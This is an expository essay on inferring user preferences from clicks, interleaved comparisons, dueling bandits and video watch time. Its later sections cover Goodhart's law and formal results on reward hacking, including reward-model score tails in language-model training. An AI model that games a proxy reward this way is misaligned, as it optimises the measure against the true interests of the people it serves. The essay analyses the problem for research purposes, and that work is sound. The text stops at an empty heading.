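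c(r | q) − c(q | r) = [c(r | q) − c(q | q)] − [c(q | r) − c(q | q)]

The left bracket is the gain in clicks from making the lower result more relevant. The right bracket is the change in clicks on the lower result from making the upper one more relevant. The theorem assumes that the left bracket is always larger, so the difference is positive. It also assumes that users' clicks depend only on how relevant the documents are, not on which documents they are, and that the rest of the list does not vary with the order of the pair. The random swaps ensure the last of these.

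The guarantee covers only the sign of the difference, not its size, but the sign is enough to sort a list. If a perfect order of the documents exists and the engine collects enough votes on every pair, an algorithm that chooses the order contradicting the fewest votes will find the perfect one. Preferences inferred from skipped results don't have this guarantee.

To test the method, the researchers ran it on the arXiv search engine for about three months and recorded 48,976 clicks from 44,399 queries. They had no relevance judgements, so they sometimes swapped one of the top eight results for the fiftieth, assuming the fiftieth was usually less relevant. When the fiftieth result was the lower one in a pair, users clicked it significantly less often than they clicked a top-five result in the same position.

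Surprisingly, users in the test were slightly more likely to click the lower result if the upper one was relevant. The researchers think that a very poor result makes people give up on the list. The upper result's relevance had a much smaller effect than the lower result's own, so the assumption about the two brackets held. But it is easy to tell the fiftieth result from the top few, and the assumption could fail for results that are closer in relevance.

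A misleading title violates the assumption that only relevance matters. Radlinski and Joachims acknowledge that an appealing abstract can draw extra clicks to a less relevant document. They say a search engine therefore needs to write snippets of consistent quality for all documents, and they suggest also considering how long users stay on a page. Conversely, users might skip a relevant paper because they already know it.

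### Comparing whole rankings

Engineers often want to compare two ranking formulas and not two results. Whereas an A/B test would show each user only one formula's list, interleaving shows every user a mixture of the two. Iizuka, Morita and Kato (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis on the Efficiency of Interleaved Comparisons*, describe a simplified version for rankings A and B that have no results in common:

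1. For the first place in the mixed list, toss a coin. Heads takes the top result from A, and tails takes the top result from B.
2. Do the same for each further place, taking A's second result or B's second result for the second place, and so on.
3. Record which ranking supplied each result, and show the user the mixed list without this information.
4. Credit each click to the ranking that supplied the result.
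5. After many searches, prefer the ranking with more credit.

The coin tosses make each ranking equally likely to supply the result in any given position, so position again distorts clicks for both rankings alike. Both are also tested on the same user and query at the same time.

Some ways of mixing lists are biased, meaning that one ranking would win on average even if users clicked at random. Suppose a scheme always takes its first result from A and its second from B. With position factors of 0.6 and 0.3, A's result gets twice as many clicks as an equally relevant one from B. Iizuka and his co-authors report that several widely used schemes, including Team Draft, have been proven unbiased in this sense. This rules out an advantage from position, but a formula that favours pages with misleading titles still has an advantage, because those pages get extra clicks wherever they appear.

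Radlinski, Kurup and Joachims tested both approaches in *How Does Clickthrough Data Reflect Retrieval Quality?* (2008). They deliberately made worse versions of the arXiv search engine's ranking, so they knew which ranking was better in each comparison. None of the absolute measures they tried, such as the number of clicks or how often users rewrote their queries, reliably put the rankings in the right order with the amount of data they had, but interleaving did. The result favours comparisons, although a deliberately worsened ranking differs from the original more crudely than two serious candidates would differ from each other.

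Iizuka and colleagues cite experiments in which interleaving was 10 to 100 times as efficient as A/B testing. In their explanation, a user clicks a result only after examining it and finding it relevant. If her chance of examining a result doesn't depend on how relevant the results are, interleaving is no more efficient than an A/B test. But if users leave once they find something good, the better ranking takes clicks away from the worse one when their results are mixed in one list.

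For example, suppose results from ranking A have a relevance of 0.5, results from ranking B have a relevance of 0.25, and a user examines a result with probability 1/(1 + x), where x is the relevance of the better results in the list. When the lists are shown separately, the click rates are 0.5/1.5 = 0.333 for A and 0.25/1.25 = 0.2 for B. Interleaving the two lists leaves A's rate at 0.333 but lowers B's to 0.25/1.5 = 0.167, because satisfied users leave before reaching B's results. The gap widens from 0.133 to 0.167 although neither ranking has changed. Interleaving therefore makes it easier to tell which ranking is better, but the gap in clicks does not measure how much better it is.

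### Learning from comparisons alone

Once an engine can compare two rankings, it can keep making comparisons and gradually settle on the best ranking. In 2009 Yisong Yue, Joachims and others described this as the dueling bandits problem. The original bandit problem is how to choose among slot machines, known in slang as "bandits", with unknown payouts. In the dueling version, an algorithm picks two options in each round, such as two ranking formulas, and compares them, for example by interleaving their results. The comparison shows only which one won and doesn't give a score for either.

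Researchers judge such an algorithm by its regret, which is what it loses by not showing the best option from the start. A common definition adds up, over all rounds, how far the best option's chance of beating each displayed option exceeds one half. If the best option would beat one displayed option 70% of the time and the other 60% of the time, that round's regret is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. A round's regret is zero only if the algorithm compares the best option with itself or with an exact equal. The algorithm has to try inferior options to learn that they are inferior, but each trial adds to its regret.

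This definition requires an option that beats each of the others more often than not. There may be no such option, because when users' tastes differ, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even if every user is consistent. The definition also depends only on how each user ranks the options, so an option that 70% of users find slightly worse than the best has the same regret as one that 70% find much worse.

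*Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) defines regret by utility instead. In coactive learning, the algorithm chooses one of the two options and the user supplies the other. A search engine shows a ranking, the user's clicks imply a somewhat better one, and the engine learns from the pair. (Developers later trained language models on similar data, people's choices between two answers.) Regret in a round is the utility of the best possible ranking minus the utility of the one shown. The aim is to keep average regret small even though the engine never observes a utility.

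The algorithm scores each ranking by a weighted sum of its features and always shows the ranking with the highest score. After each round, it adds to its weights the features of the user's ranking minus the features of its own. The guarantee assumes that true utility is also a weighted sum of these features, and that the user's correction recovers at least a fraction α of the distance to the best ranking. For example, if the engine shows a ranking worth 4, the best is worth 10 and α is 0.1, the correction must be worth at least 4.6. When a correction is worth less than this, the shortfall is ξ. Over T rounds, the average regret is then at most

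(total of ξ) / (αT) + 2R‖w‖ / (α√T),

where R is the maximum length of a feature vector and ‖w‖ is the length of the true weights.

The square root comes from how the algorithm's weights change. Each update moves them in the direction of the true weights by exactly the utility that the user's correction gained. But their length can't grow faster than 2R√T, because the algorithm always shows the ranking that it currently scores highest. The total gain from corrections over T rounds is therefore at most 2R‖w‖√T, and the average gain per round is at most 2R‖w‖/√T. If each correction recovers a fixed share of the missing utility, the average missing utility has to shrink too, and four times as many rounds halve this part of the bound.

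Purely ordinal data can limit a loss in cardinal utility because the assumptions about weighted sums and about α supply the cardinal information. The ξ term in the bound shows what happens if those assumptions fail. If users keep clicking pages with misleading titles, their "corrections" keep making the ranking worse, ξ is positive round after round, and the average regret need not approach zero. In a simulation with noisy relevance labels, the regret did level off above zero.

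To test whether clicks imply better rankings, Shivaswamy and Joachims used data from the 16 students in phase two of the eye-tracking experiments. They took the results list from a student's first query on each question and moved every result the student had clicked, including in later searches, to the top. They then scored both lists using judges' assessments of relevance and a standard formula that gives more weight to relevant results near the top. The new list was better about 60% of the time and worse about 10% of the time. Most of the rest were ties because the student had clicked only the top result or nothing, which left the list unchanged. Clicks also gave accurate preferences for students who saw the swapped or reversed rankings. This supports the assumption that corrections usually improve the ranking, but the guarantee also requires them to recover a steady share of the possible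 improvement.

### The order of clicks

More recently, *IncVNM* (Wei and Liu, 2026) proposes a recommender that treats clicks as comparisons between products with uncertain outcomes, such as shares. Wei and Liu assume that a user prefers each product she clicks to those she clicks later, and prefers the last one she clicks to everything she leaves unclicked. A list of eight shares with at least one click therefore yields seven basic comparisons. Since each share is in effect a lottery over returns, the system can use these comparisons to estimate the user's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function and apply it to shares she has never seen.

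Wei and Liu tested the system on 463 shares from the S&P 500 index, and it outperformed four alternatives, even when they introduced random errors into up to half of the click sequences. But a simulation generated the user's clicks from a known utility function. The experiment shows that the system can recover preferences if people click in order of preference, but it did not test whether they do.

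The eye-tracking experiments give some reason to doubt Wei and Liu's assumption that earlier clicks are on better results. Joachims and colleagues tested the opposite assumption, that later clicks are on better results, and in phase one judges of the abstracts agreed with it 67.2% of the time. Wei and Liu's assumption would have been right in only about a third of those cases. With reversed rankings, the later click was better only 28.6% of the time, although there were very few observations. The researchers suggest that students who saw poor rankings looked through more of the list before their first click, so even their early clicks were well informed. If so, the meaning of click order depends on the quality of the list. People picking shares may behave differently from students looking up facts, but finding out would require a test with real users. Wei and Liu's comparisons with unclicked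 products are also weak because they include products below the last click, which the user may not have looked at.

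## Watch time and reading time, 2012–2022

Comparing clicks can cancel the effect of a result's position, but not the effect of a misleading title, which is specific to one result. Watch time is a partial remedy because viewers decide whether to keep watching a video as they see it, whereas they decide whether to click before seeing any of it.

YouTube switched its focus from views to watch time in 2012. In a post called *YouTube Now: Why We Focus on Watch Time*, it said that it aimed to increase the total time a viewer would go on to spend on the site, including on later videos. It reasoned that people who watch more are presumably happier with what they have found, and that more watching gives the site's partners more opportunities to earn revenue. The first reason is a claim that there is a monotone relation between minutes watched and satisfaction, while the second would apply even without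 such a relation.

Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* says YouTube switched to watch time on 15 March and views plummeted. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reports that time per video rose from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95. YouTube says total viewing time increased immediately, but Softpedia says it fell along with views. Later that year, YouTube began ranking search results by watch time too, and summed up its tests as "less clicking, more watching". None of these figures shows whether viewers were happier.

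### Reading time and satisfied clicks

Search engines and news sites had the same difficulty with titles and headlines, and many adopted dwell time, the time a user stays on a page after clicking. Search researchers often count a click as "satisfied" if the user stays for at least 30 seconds.

The 30-second threshold relies on a weaker assumption than the raw number of seconds does, namely that people who stay that long are usually more satisfied than people who leave sooner. A reader who leaves an article open while she makes tea counts as one satisfied click, whereas she could outweigh dozens of other readers in an average of seconds. But the threshold can't distinguish a good page from an excellent one if people stay on both. It can also give the wrong result for a single page, because someone who wants a shop's opening hours may find them in five seconds and leave satisfied, while someone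 else spends two minutes failing to find them.

### Predicting minutes with weighted clicks

To rank videos by watch time, a site has to predict it. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) described YouTube's method, weighted logistic regression, which adapts a standard technique for predicting a yes-or-no outcome such as a click. The Morning Paper (2016) summarises the paper under the same title.

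The adaptation is to weight each clicked impression by the minutes watched, and to give each unclicked impression a weight of one. (An impression is one occasion on which the site offers a video to a user.) Suppose N impressions have identical features, and users click on k of them and watch for T₁, …, Tₖ minutes. The regression assigns all of them the same probability p, which it chooses to maximise the weighted log-likelihood

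(T₁ + … + Tₖ) log p + (N − k) log(1 − p).

Setting the derivative to zero gives the odds:

p / (1 − p) = (T₁ + … + Tₖ) / (N − k).

Dividing the top and bottom of the right-hand side by N gives E[T] / (1 − P), where E[T] is the average watch time per impression, counting unclicked impressions as zero, and P is the click rate. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (Zhan, Pei and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar derivation and puts YouTube's click rate at around 0.01. At that rate, the odds are within about 1% of expected watch time. For example, if 1,000 impressions produce 10 clicks and 50 minutes of viewing, the odds are 50/990 = 0.0505, and the average is 0.05 minutes.

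Expected watch time per impression equals the click rate multiplied by the average minutes watched per click. A video with a misleading thumbnail that gets clicks on 10% of impressions, but is watched for an average of only half a minute per click, scores 0.05 minutes. A video with an accurate thumbnail, a 3% click rate and an average of four minutes per click scores 0.12. The misleading thumbnail still raises the first video's click rate, but the short viewings lower its score. However, the site now has to treat minutes as a cardinal scale, because the score counts one ten-minute viewing the same as ten one-minute viewings.

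Kuaishou, a Chinese app, plays short videos full-screen one after another, so there are no clicks to weight. Zhan and colleagues instead counted a viewing as positive if it was longer than 60% of all viewings. With 40% of viewings positive, the odds no longer approximate expected watch time, so the researchers had to correct for this. Even then, the weighting method's average error was 65.7, against 28.2 for a model that predicted watch time directly. But the weighting method put slightly more pairs of viewings in the right order, 69.4% against 68.4%.

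### Long videos collect more minutes

In its 2012 post, YouTube reported that some creators were already making shorter videos to raise the share that viewers completed, while others were making longer ones to collect more minutes, and it advised against both.

Suppose a user abandons a 60-minute lecture after 6 minutes and watches a 3-minute clip to the end. The lecture has the longer watch time, 6 minutes to 3, but the clip has the higher completion rate, 100% to 10%. Video length affects both measures, because people generally spend more minutes on longer videos and complete a larger share of shorter ones. Researchers call this duration bias. In *DVR*, Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2022) found both patterns in data from WeChat Channels, another Chinese short-video service. They use "true preference" to mean the user's interest in a video, which their data do not record.

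Zheng and colleagues compared seven trained recommenders with a rule that ignores the user and always recommends the longest videos. The rule's top recommendations had a total watch time within 2% of the best trained model's. It also produced 3,679 "bad cases", in which the user left within two seconds, compared with 3,850 for random recommendations and 3,515 to 3,568 for the trained models. So the models had learned that long videos get more watch time, but little about individual users. They also predicted too much watch time for long videos and too little for short ones.

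The bias can also reinforce itself. Zhan and colleagues found that Kuaishou showed its users progressively more long videos over 11 months. The app's models then learned from the resulting logs, in which long videos made up a larger share.

### Comparing videos of similar length

If a user watches 50 seconds of one 60-second video and 5 seconds of another, she probably prefers the first. The corrections to watch time start from such comparisons between videos of equal length.

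Zhan and colleagues grouped viewings by video length and replaced each watch time with its quantile, the share of viewings in the group that lasted no longer. They trained a single model to predict quantiles for all the groups. To rank videos, the app converts each predicted quantile back into a watch time, using the distribution of watch times in the video's group, and sorts by the result.

The researchers trained the model on 1.2 billion Kuaishou viewings and tested it on another 135 million. With videos split into 30 groups by length, a version that also used length as a separate input put 71.5% of pairs in the right order. Using more groups made the lengths within each group more similar but left fewer viewings to estimate its quantiles from, and accuracy fell slightly at 50 and 100 groups. In a 24-hour A/B test, the same version increased watch time by 0.746% over direct prediction,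 while weighted logistic regression increased it by 0.184%. The researchers say a typical improvement is around 0.1%. Kuaishou adopted the method.

The same test gives little sign that users liked the recommendations more. With the quantile method, likes, follows, shares and comments didn't change by more than chance would explain. Weighted logistic regression, which gained less watch time, raised likes by 1.0%, outside the range of about ±0.5% that Zhan and colleagues attribute to chance. But a single day's test is weak evidence for preferring it.

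Zheng and colleagues proposed a different measure, watch-time gain. It takes the watch time for one viewing, subtracts the average for videos of about the same length, and divides the result by the standard deviation for that length. Suppose viewers of hour-long videos watch for 10 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 8, and viewers of 3-minute videos watch for 2 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The abandoned lecture then scores (6 − 10)/8 = −0.5, and the clip scores (3 − 2)/0.8 = 1.25.

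The two repairs rank the lecture and the clip in opposite orders. Zhan's method improves the prediction of watch time but keeps watch time as the proxy. It converts its predictions back into minutes, so even with perfect predictions it would rank the lecture first, by 6 minutes to 3. Watch-time gain is a new proxy, and it ranks the clip first.

As expected, models trained to predict watch-time gain scored several times higher on that measure. The number of bad cases among their top ten recommendations is more informative, and it fell by about 7% on WeChat data and by 10% or more on Kuaishou data. The recommended videos also became more varied in length. In two of the models, the share of 60-second videos among WeChat recommendations fell from more than half to about 19%. Zheng and colleagues did not run a live test.

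### What equal quantiles assume

Among videos of similar length, a higher quantile or gain can show that a user prefers one video to another. Comparing a long lecture with a short clip also requires assuming that equal scores in different length groups mean equal preference. In effect, this assumes that people's liking for the videos they see is distributed the same way at every length. Zheng and colleagues need this assumption to conclude that a short video with a gain of 1 is "definitely better" than a long one with a gain of 0.5.

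Suppose five lectures are worth 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 to a user, five clips are worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and within each group she watches the videos she values more for longer. Ranking videos by their watch-time quantile within each group puts the best clip level with the best lecture and above the other four lectures, although she would prefer any lecture to any clip. More data of this kind can't expose the mistake, because the quantiles would be the same if the clips were worth 6 to 10 and the lectures 1 to 5.

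The assumption could easily be false on a real site. If a recommender shows lectures only to people who love lectures but shows clips to everybody, the average lecture viewing will reflect more interest than the average clip viewing. Scoring each viewing against its own group erases that difference. Zheng and colleagues build the assumption into their training as well. They train a second model to predict a video's length from its predicted gain, and they train the recommender to make that prediction inaccurate. If users do prefer longer videos, this suppresses part of their preference.

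Going back to raw minutes doesn't avoid the problem, because it assumes that equal minutes mean equal preference. Ranking lectures against clips requires some way to compare how much preference a minute of each indicates, and watch times alone don't provide one.

### How long would she have watched?

*Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) reports that when users finished a video, they liked and forwarded it more often if it was longer, in data from both Kuaishou and WeChat. Likes are an imperfect proxy, but this suggests that finishing a short video often reveals less interest than finishing a long one.

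They attribute this to the video's length, which caps the watch time we can observe. They define counterfactual watch time as how long the user would watch if the video were long enough. We observe it when she stops early, but if she finishes, we know only that it is at least the length of the video. In the example, her counterfactual watch time is 6 minutes for the lecture and 3 minutes or more for the clip, so we can't tell from these two viewings which is longer.

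To connect this time with interest, Zhao and colleagues assume that a user gets a total reward of ω log(w + 1) from watching for w seconds, where ω rises with her interest, and that each second costs her q. Her marginal reward is ω/(w + 1). She stops when this falls to q, so

w = ω/q − 1.

If q is 0.1, a user with ω = 2 wants to watch for 19 seconds and one with ω = 5 for 49 seconds. Both finish a 15-second video, so their watch times are identical and no rescaling can show which user was more interested. A 30-second video distinguishes them, because the first user stops at 19 seconds and the second finishes it.

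The model fits the observed watch time for an unfinished video, but for a finished one its prediction only has to be at least the video's length. Medical statisticians handle data from patients who are still alive at the end of a trial in much the same way. The model can then use features of the user and the video to estimate how much longer the user would have watched if a finished video had continued.

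In offline tests on three datasets, this model beat the earlier methods in almost every comparison. On the WeChat data, where users finished 45.5% of videos, quantiles and watch-time gain ordered watch times worse than plain prediction of minutes in two of three model designs. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the large number of finished videos, which those methods treat as equally interesting. However, their tests of user interest used a label derived from watch time that counts any finished video below a certain length as interesting, which is close to the assumption they criticise. In a one-week live test on a commercial platform, the model increased average watch time by 2.9%, but Zhao and colleagues did not report whether users were more satisfied.

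The method replaces one way of converting watch time into interest with another. It assumes that wanting to watch two videos for the same time means being equally interested in both, and that each second of watching is equally burdensome to every user. But someone may want exactly two minutes of a weather forecast and value them highly. The method also assumes that viewers stop as soon as watching is no longer worthwhile to them, so it doesn't account for those who keep watching when they would rather not, like the party guest who keeps eating potato chips he doesn't want. Engineers continue to refine these corrections, and *DADF* (2026) proposes another for watch-time prediction.

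### Surveys and predicted satisfaction

In a survey, a user can rate a lecture and a clip on the same scale, which watch time does not provide. Most viewings have no survey answer, so a platform trains a model on the answers it has to predict the rest. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes such a model for short videos.

YouTube moved towards combining several signals. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) presented a ranking system with competing objectives. These fall into engagement, such as clicks and time spent, and satisfaction, such as likes and dismissals (Elfrink, 2019, *How YouTube is Recommending Your Next Video*). The system predicts each kind of behaviour and combines the predictions into one score. This brings back the need for a cardinal scale, since someone has to decide how many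 predicted minutes a predicted like is worth. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube had new internal metrics, but the company declined to discuss them and did not say whether it had abandoned watch time.

*Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by YouTube engineers, is more specific. It gives the system's main reward as "user satisfaction on watches", which it defines only by reference to earlier work. The system estimates how much satisfaction a user will get over time if she clicks on a video, and subtracts the estimate for leaving the list without clicking. It multiplies this difference, called the lift, by the probability that she clicks on the video rather than leaving, given that she does one or the other when she reaches it.

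YouTube first used the system for the suggestions beside a playing video, then on its home page and for Shorts. In live tests, an early version improved the long-term satisfaction metric by 0.21%, and a better model of how people scan a list added 0.66%. When the engineers set the value of leaving the list to zero, suggestions beside the video contributed 0.2% more to the metric, but the site-wide total fell by 0.46%. Users who leave one list may find something better elsewhere on YouTube, so making that list more successful can leave them worse off by the company's own measure.

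The available descriptions for 2025 and 2026 are second-hand. OutlierKit's *Which YouTube Metric Matters Most?* reports that YouTube wants people to feel their time was well spent and to come back, and that it considers click-through rate, watch time, likes, dislikes, comments and surveys together. Tubular Labs' *What Is YouTube Watch Time?* also lists surveys, likes and shares alongside watch time. OutlierKit also says the weights differ by person and device. If so, YouTube has no fixed weighting of minutes relative to likes or survey answers, and a creator can't tell from her own totals how YouTube values them.

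## How optimising an imperfect proxy fails, 2018–2026

When YouTube began to reward watch time, some creators made longer videos to collect more minutes, so the switch itself changed what a minute signified. Goodhart's law covers this and several other ways in which a proxy fails once somebody tries to raise it. The law takes its name from the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the observation in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind it, all of which can affect a video site:

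- Selection on noise: the video with the longest watch time may owe its place partly to a viewer who fell asleep.
- Extreme cases: minutes may rise with enjoyment among ordinary videos, while the longest viewings of all are of ten-hour recordings of rain.
- Broken causal links: enjoyment makes people watch for longer, but a site that plays the next video automatically can add minutes without adding enjoyment.
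- Strategic response: creators who know that the site ranks by minutes pad their videos.

Most research on these mechanisms is mathematical. It treats true preference as a given number, usually called true utility or true reward, and examines how that number changes as a system raises the proxy.

### Choosing the top of a noisy list

Suppose the videos on a site have true preferences V with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The proxy is U = V + X, where X is an independent error with a mean of zero and the same standard deviation. If both follow a normal distribution, the expected preference for a video with proxy U is

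50 + ½(U − 50).

A video with a proxy of 80 is therefore worth 65 on average, because half of its lead over the average video is luck. With other variances, the share of the lead that reflects real value is the variance of V divided by the variance of U, so a noisier proxy overstates the value of high-scoring videos by more.

Selecting by the proxy still helps. If the site picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 such videos, the winner will have a proxy score of about 96 and a true preference of about 73. A site that could observe preferences directly would find a video with a true preference of about 82. Picking by the proxy thus achieves about 70% of the available gain, but only half the gain implied by the proxy score. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this shortfall with the winner's curse in auctions, where the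 highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

In this example a higher proxy always means a higher expected preference, but that isn't true of every kind of error. The economist Paul Milgrom published the general condition in 1981. Let f(u | v) be the probability density of a proxy of u for a video of preference v. The condition, known as the monotone likelihood ratio property, is that whenever v′ is greater than v, the ratio f(u | v′) / f(u | v) rises with u. Bayes' rule shows why this matters:

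odds of v′ against v, given u = odds beforehand × f(u | v′) / f(u | v).

If the ratio rises with u, a higher proxy value raises the odds of the better of any two preference levels, whatever mix of videos the site started with. The distribution of preference then shifts upwards in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance, so expected preference rises on any scale that keeps the order. The condition is also necessary for this to hold for every mix, because in a mix of only two levels, expected preference rises with u only if the ratio does.

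### Errors with heavy tails

Now suppose half of the videos are worth 1 and half are worth 0. The table shows the chance that a video is worth 1, given its proxy, when the error is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and when it follows a standard Cauchy distribution. The Cauchy distribution also peaks in the middle but produces very large errors far more often.

| Proxy | Chance of a good video, normal errors | Chance of a good video, Cauchy errors |
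|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 33% |
| 1 | 62% | 67% |
| 2 | 82% | 71% |
| 5 | 98.9% | 60% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 55% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 50.5% |

Normal errors satisfy Milgrom's condition, but Cauchy errors violate it. With Cauchy errors, a video that scores 10 is less likely to be good than one that scores 2, and a score of 100 is almost no evidence either way. Phones that people leave playing overnight could produce such errors in watch time.

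Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved general results for a proxy that is the sum of true utility and an independent error. Suppose a site picks only videos whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, and then raises the threshold. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a level falls more slowly than any exponential as the level rises. If the error is heavy-tailed, in a slightly stronger sense than this, and the tail of utility is sufficiently lighter, the average utility of the picked videos eventually returns to the average of all videos. This happens because an enormous score most likely comes from an enormous error and an ordinary utility. They call this result "catastrophic Goodhart". If the tail of the error instead falls faster than any exponential, as a normal tail does, and utility has no upper limit, the average utility of the picked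 videos grows without limit.

Both results require the error to be independent of utility, which Kwa and colleagues say seems false in practice. Dependent errors can do even more harm than heavy tails. Suppose the errors are normal, but their standard deviation is 1 for good videos and 2 for worthless ones, perhaps because their makers gamble on more outlandish titles. A video with a proxy score of 1 then has a 69% chance of being good, but one with a score of 5 has only a 1.5% chance. A site that picks only the highest scores will do much worse than one that picks at random.

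Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models, the learned proxies that developers use to train language models. The scores looked light-tailed for most samples, including 16,000 texts written by a language model, although one model's scores for random text were ambiguous. They also searched for texts with extreme scores but found none that scored high enough to cause the catastrophic result. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed too. However, other researchers have found that quality falls when training pushes such scores too high, and Kwa and colleagues think this happens because errors depend on utility.

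Capping a proxy, as the 30-second threshold for a "satisfied" click does, removes its heavy tail but also hides real differences among the highest values. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to account for huge gains and losses if its designers capped the profit that counts as reward.

### What the proxy leaves out

In the example so far, the site only chooses among existing videos. A company can also change its product, and then the harm depends on what it gives up to raise the proxy. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell modelled this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), and Neth restates and criticises their argument.

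In the model, a state of the world has several features, and true utility rises with all of them. The proxy rises with some features and omits the others. Each feature has a lowest possible value, and raising any feature uses more of a limited supply of resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that wherever the proxy reaches its maximum, every omitted feature is at its lowest possible value. If an omitted feature were higher, lowering it slightly would free resources to raise a feature that the proxy includes. The proxy would then rise, so it can't have been at its maximum.

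In Neth's example, x might be happiness and y beauty. Utility is x + y, and the proxy is x. Neither x nor y can be negative, and 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20. The table follows one route from (3, 3), on which only x rises until 2^x + 2^y reaches 20.

| Stage | x (the proxy) | y | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Cost limit reached | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Trading y for x | 4 | 2 | 6 |
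| Proxy at its maximum | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The proxy rises at every stage, but utility rises only while there is budget to spare. After that, each gain in x requires a larger cut in y. Raising x from 3.58 to 4 requires cutting y by one unit, and raising it by the last quarter of a unit requires cutting y by two. But if we start from (2, 2), optimising the proxy ends at the same point and raises utility from 4 to 4.25.

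The theorem alone therefore doesn't establish that optimising the proxy is harmful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called Compactness, which requires that, for any level of utility, the states that satisfy the resource constraint and have at least that much utility form a closed and bounded set, even without the lower limits on features. Under this condition, optimising the proxy will push utility below any given level, as long as some feature the proxy omits can fall far enough.

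Neth objects that y may not be able to fall far enough to lower utility overall. His example satisfies Compactness, but from (2, 2) utility ends up higher because y can't go below zero. He also points out that Compactness excludes every utility function with a lower bound. Replacing x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x + y)) doesn't change how utility ranks states or how the proxy misleads us, but Compactness no longer holds. Compactness is a poor explanation of the failure because, unlike the failure, it depends on the scale chosen for utility.

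He proposes two other conditions:

- Minimal Balance: in every affordable state with the highest possible utility, some ignored feature is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then never produces the best state.
- Actual Balance: some ignored feature is above its minimum at the start, and every affordable state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the start. Maximising the proxy then leaves us worse off than when we began.

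Both conditions hold from (3, 3), but only Minimal Balance holds from (2, 2). Both still hold after any strictly increasing rescaling of utility. Minimal Balance holds even after changes that reorder inferior states, as long as the best states stay the same. Either condition can fail, and then leaving something out of the proxy may be harmless. For example, if utility is x + 2y, the cost limit is x + y ≤ 5 and the proxy is y, the same state maximises both the proxy and utility.

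Ordinal information is therefore enough to show that optimising a proxy does harm, but measuring the harm takes cardinal information. In the example, the best feasible state has x and y both at 3.32 and a utility of 6.64. Maximising the proxy gives 2.4 units less than that state and 1.75 less than the start at (3, 3). Neth uses the shortfall from the best state to decide when a proxy is worth having. If measuring and maximising true utility would use up less than 2.4 units, the company should do that instead.

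Neth notes that the theorem also covers proxies that only correlate with value, such as watch time. The proxy only has to rise with the features it measures. If utility is x, the proxy is y, and the two compete for the same limited resources, maximising y pushes x to its minimum, however closely they were correlated beforehand. The argument concerns where optimisation ends, not how quickly it gets there, so a company that optimises gently may never reach the harmful region.

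### Adding up over a session

A recommender makes many choices in a session, and companies usually judge it by totals. Suppose three videos are worth 1, 2 and 4 to users, who watch them for 10, 14 and 15 minutes respectively. Watch time then ranks the videos correctly.

| Session | Minutes | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Two videos worth 2 each | 14 + 14 = 28 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| One worth 1, then one worth 4 | 10 + 15 = 25 | 1 + 4 = 5 |

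Total minutes favour the worse session because minutes compress the gap between the two better videos, so the excellent video can't make up for the poor one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example of a cleaning robot. Its true rewards for cleaning the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 3, but the proxy gives it 1 for each room. Cleaning the attic and the bedroom therefore gets a higher proxy reward than cleaning only the kitchen (2 against 1), but a lower true reward (2.5 against 3). If the kitchen were worth only 2, the proxy would never rank a worse set of rooms above a better one.

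They call a proxy "unhackable" if no change of policy can raise its expected total while lowering the expected total of true reward. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. If the system can adopt any policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as true reward does, or if either the proxy or true reward is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same expected total. For example, a proxy that awards one point whatever happens is unhackable but useless.

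Randomisation makes the requirement this strict. Suppose the proxy and the true reward agree on which policies are best and worst, and consider mixtures that follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. Any other policy is as good as one of these mixtures by true reward, and as good as a possibly different one by the proxy. If the two mixtures have different values of λ, a mixture halfway between them is better than the policy by one measure and worse by the other, so the proxy is hackable. For an unhackable proxy, the two values must therefore match for every policy, which makes the proxy's expected total an affine function of the true one. A proxy must meet the same condition to rank gambles correctly by their averages, since a randomised policy is a gamble over outcomes. Skalse and colleagues extend the result to policies that randomise only from step to step,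 and show that considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't relax the requirement.

The requirement is looser when there are only finitely many policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, some non-trivial proxy is unhackable without ranking the policies exactly as true reward does. This could apply to a company choosing between ten fixed ranking formulas, but not to a recommender that can adjust its probabilities continuously. The theorem shows only that such a proxy exists, so the company would still have to find it.

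Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition of hackability is arguably too strict, because a proxy counts as hackable if it reverses the order of a single pair of policies, even if training would never reach either one. They conclude that designers who optimise a reward must restrict the policies a system can adopt or limit how hard it optimises.

### Staying near the behaviour behind the correlation

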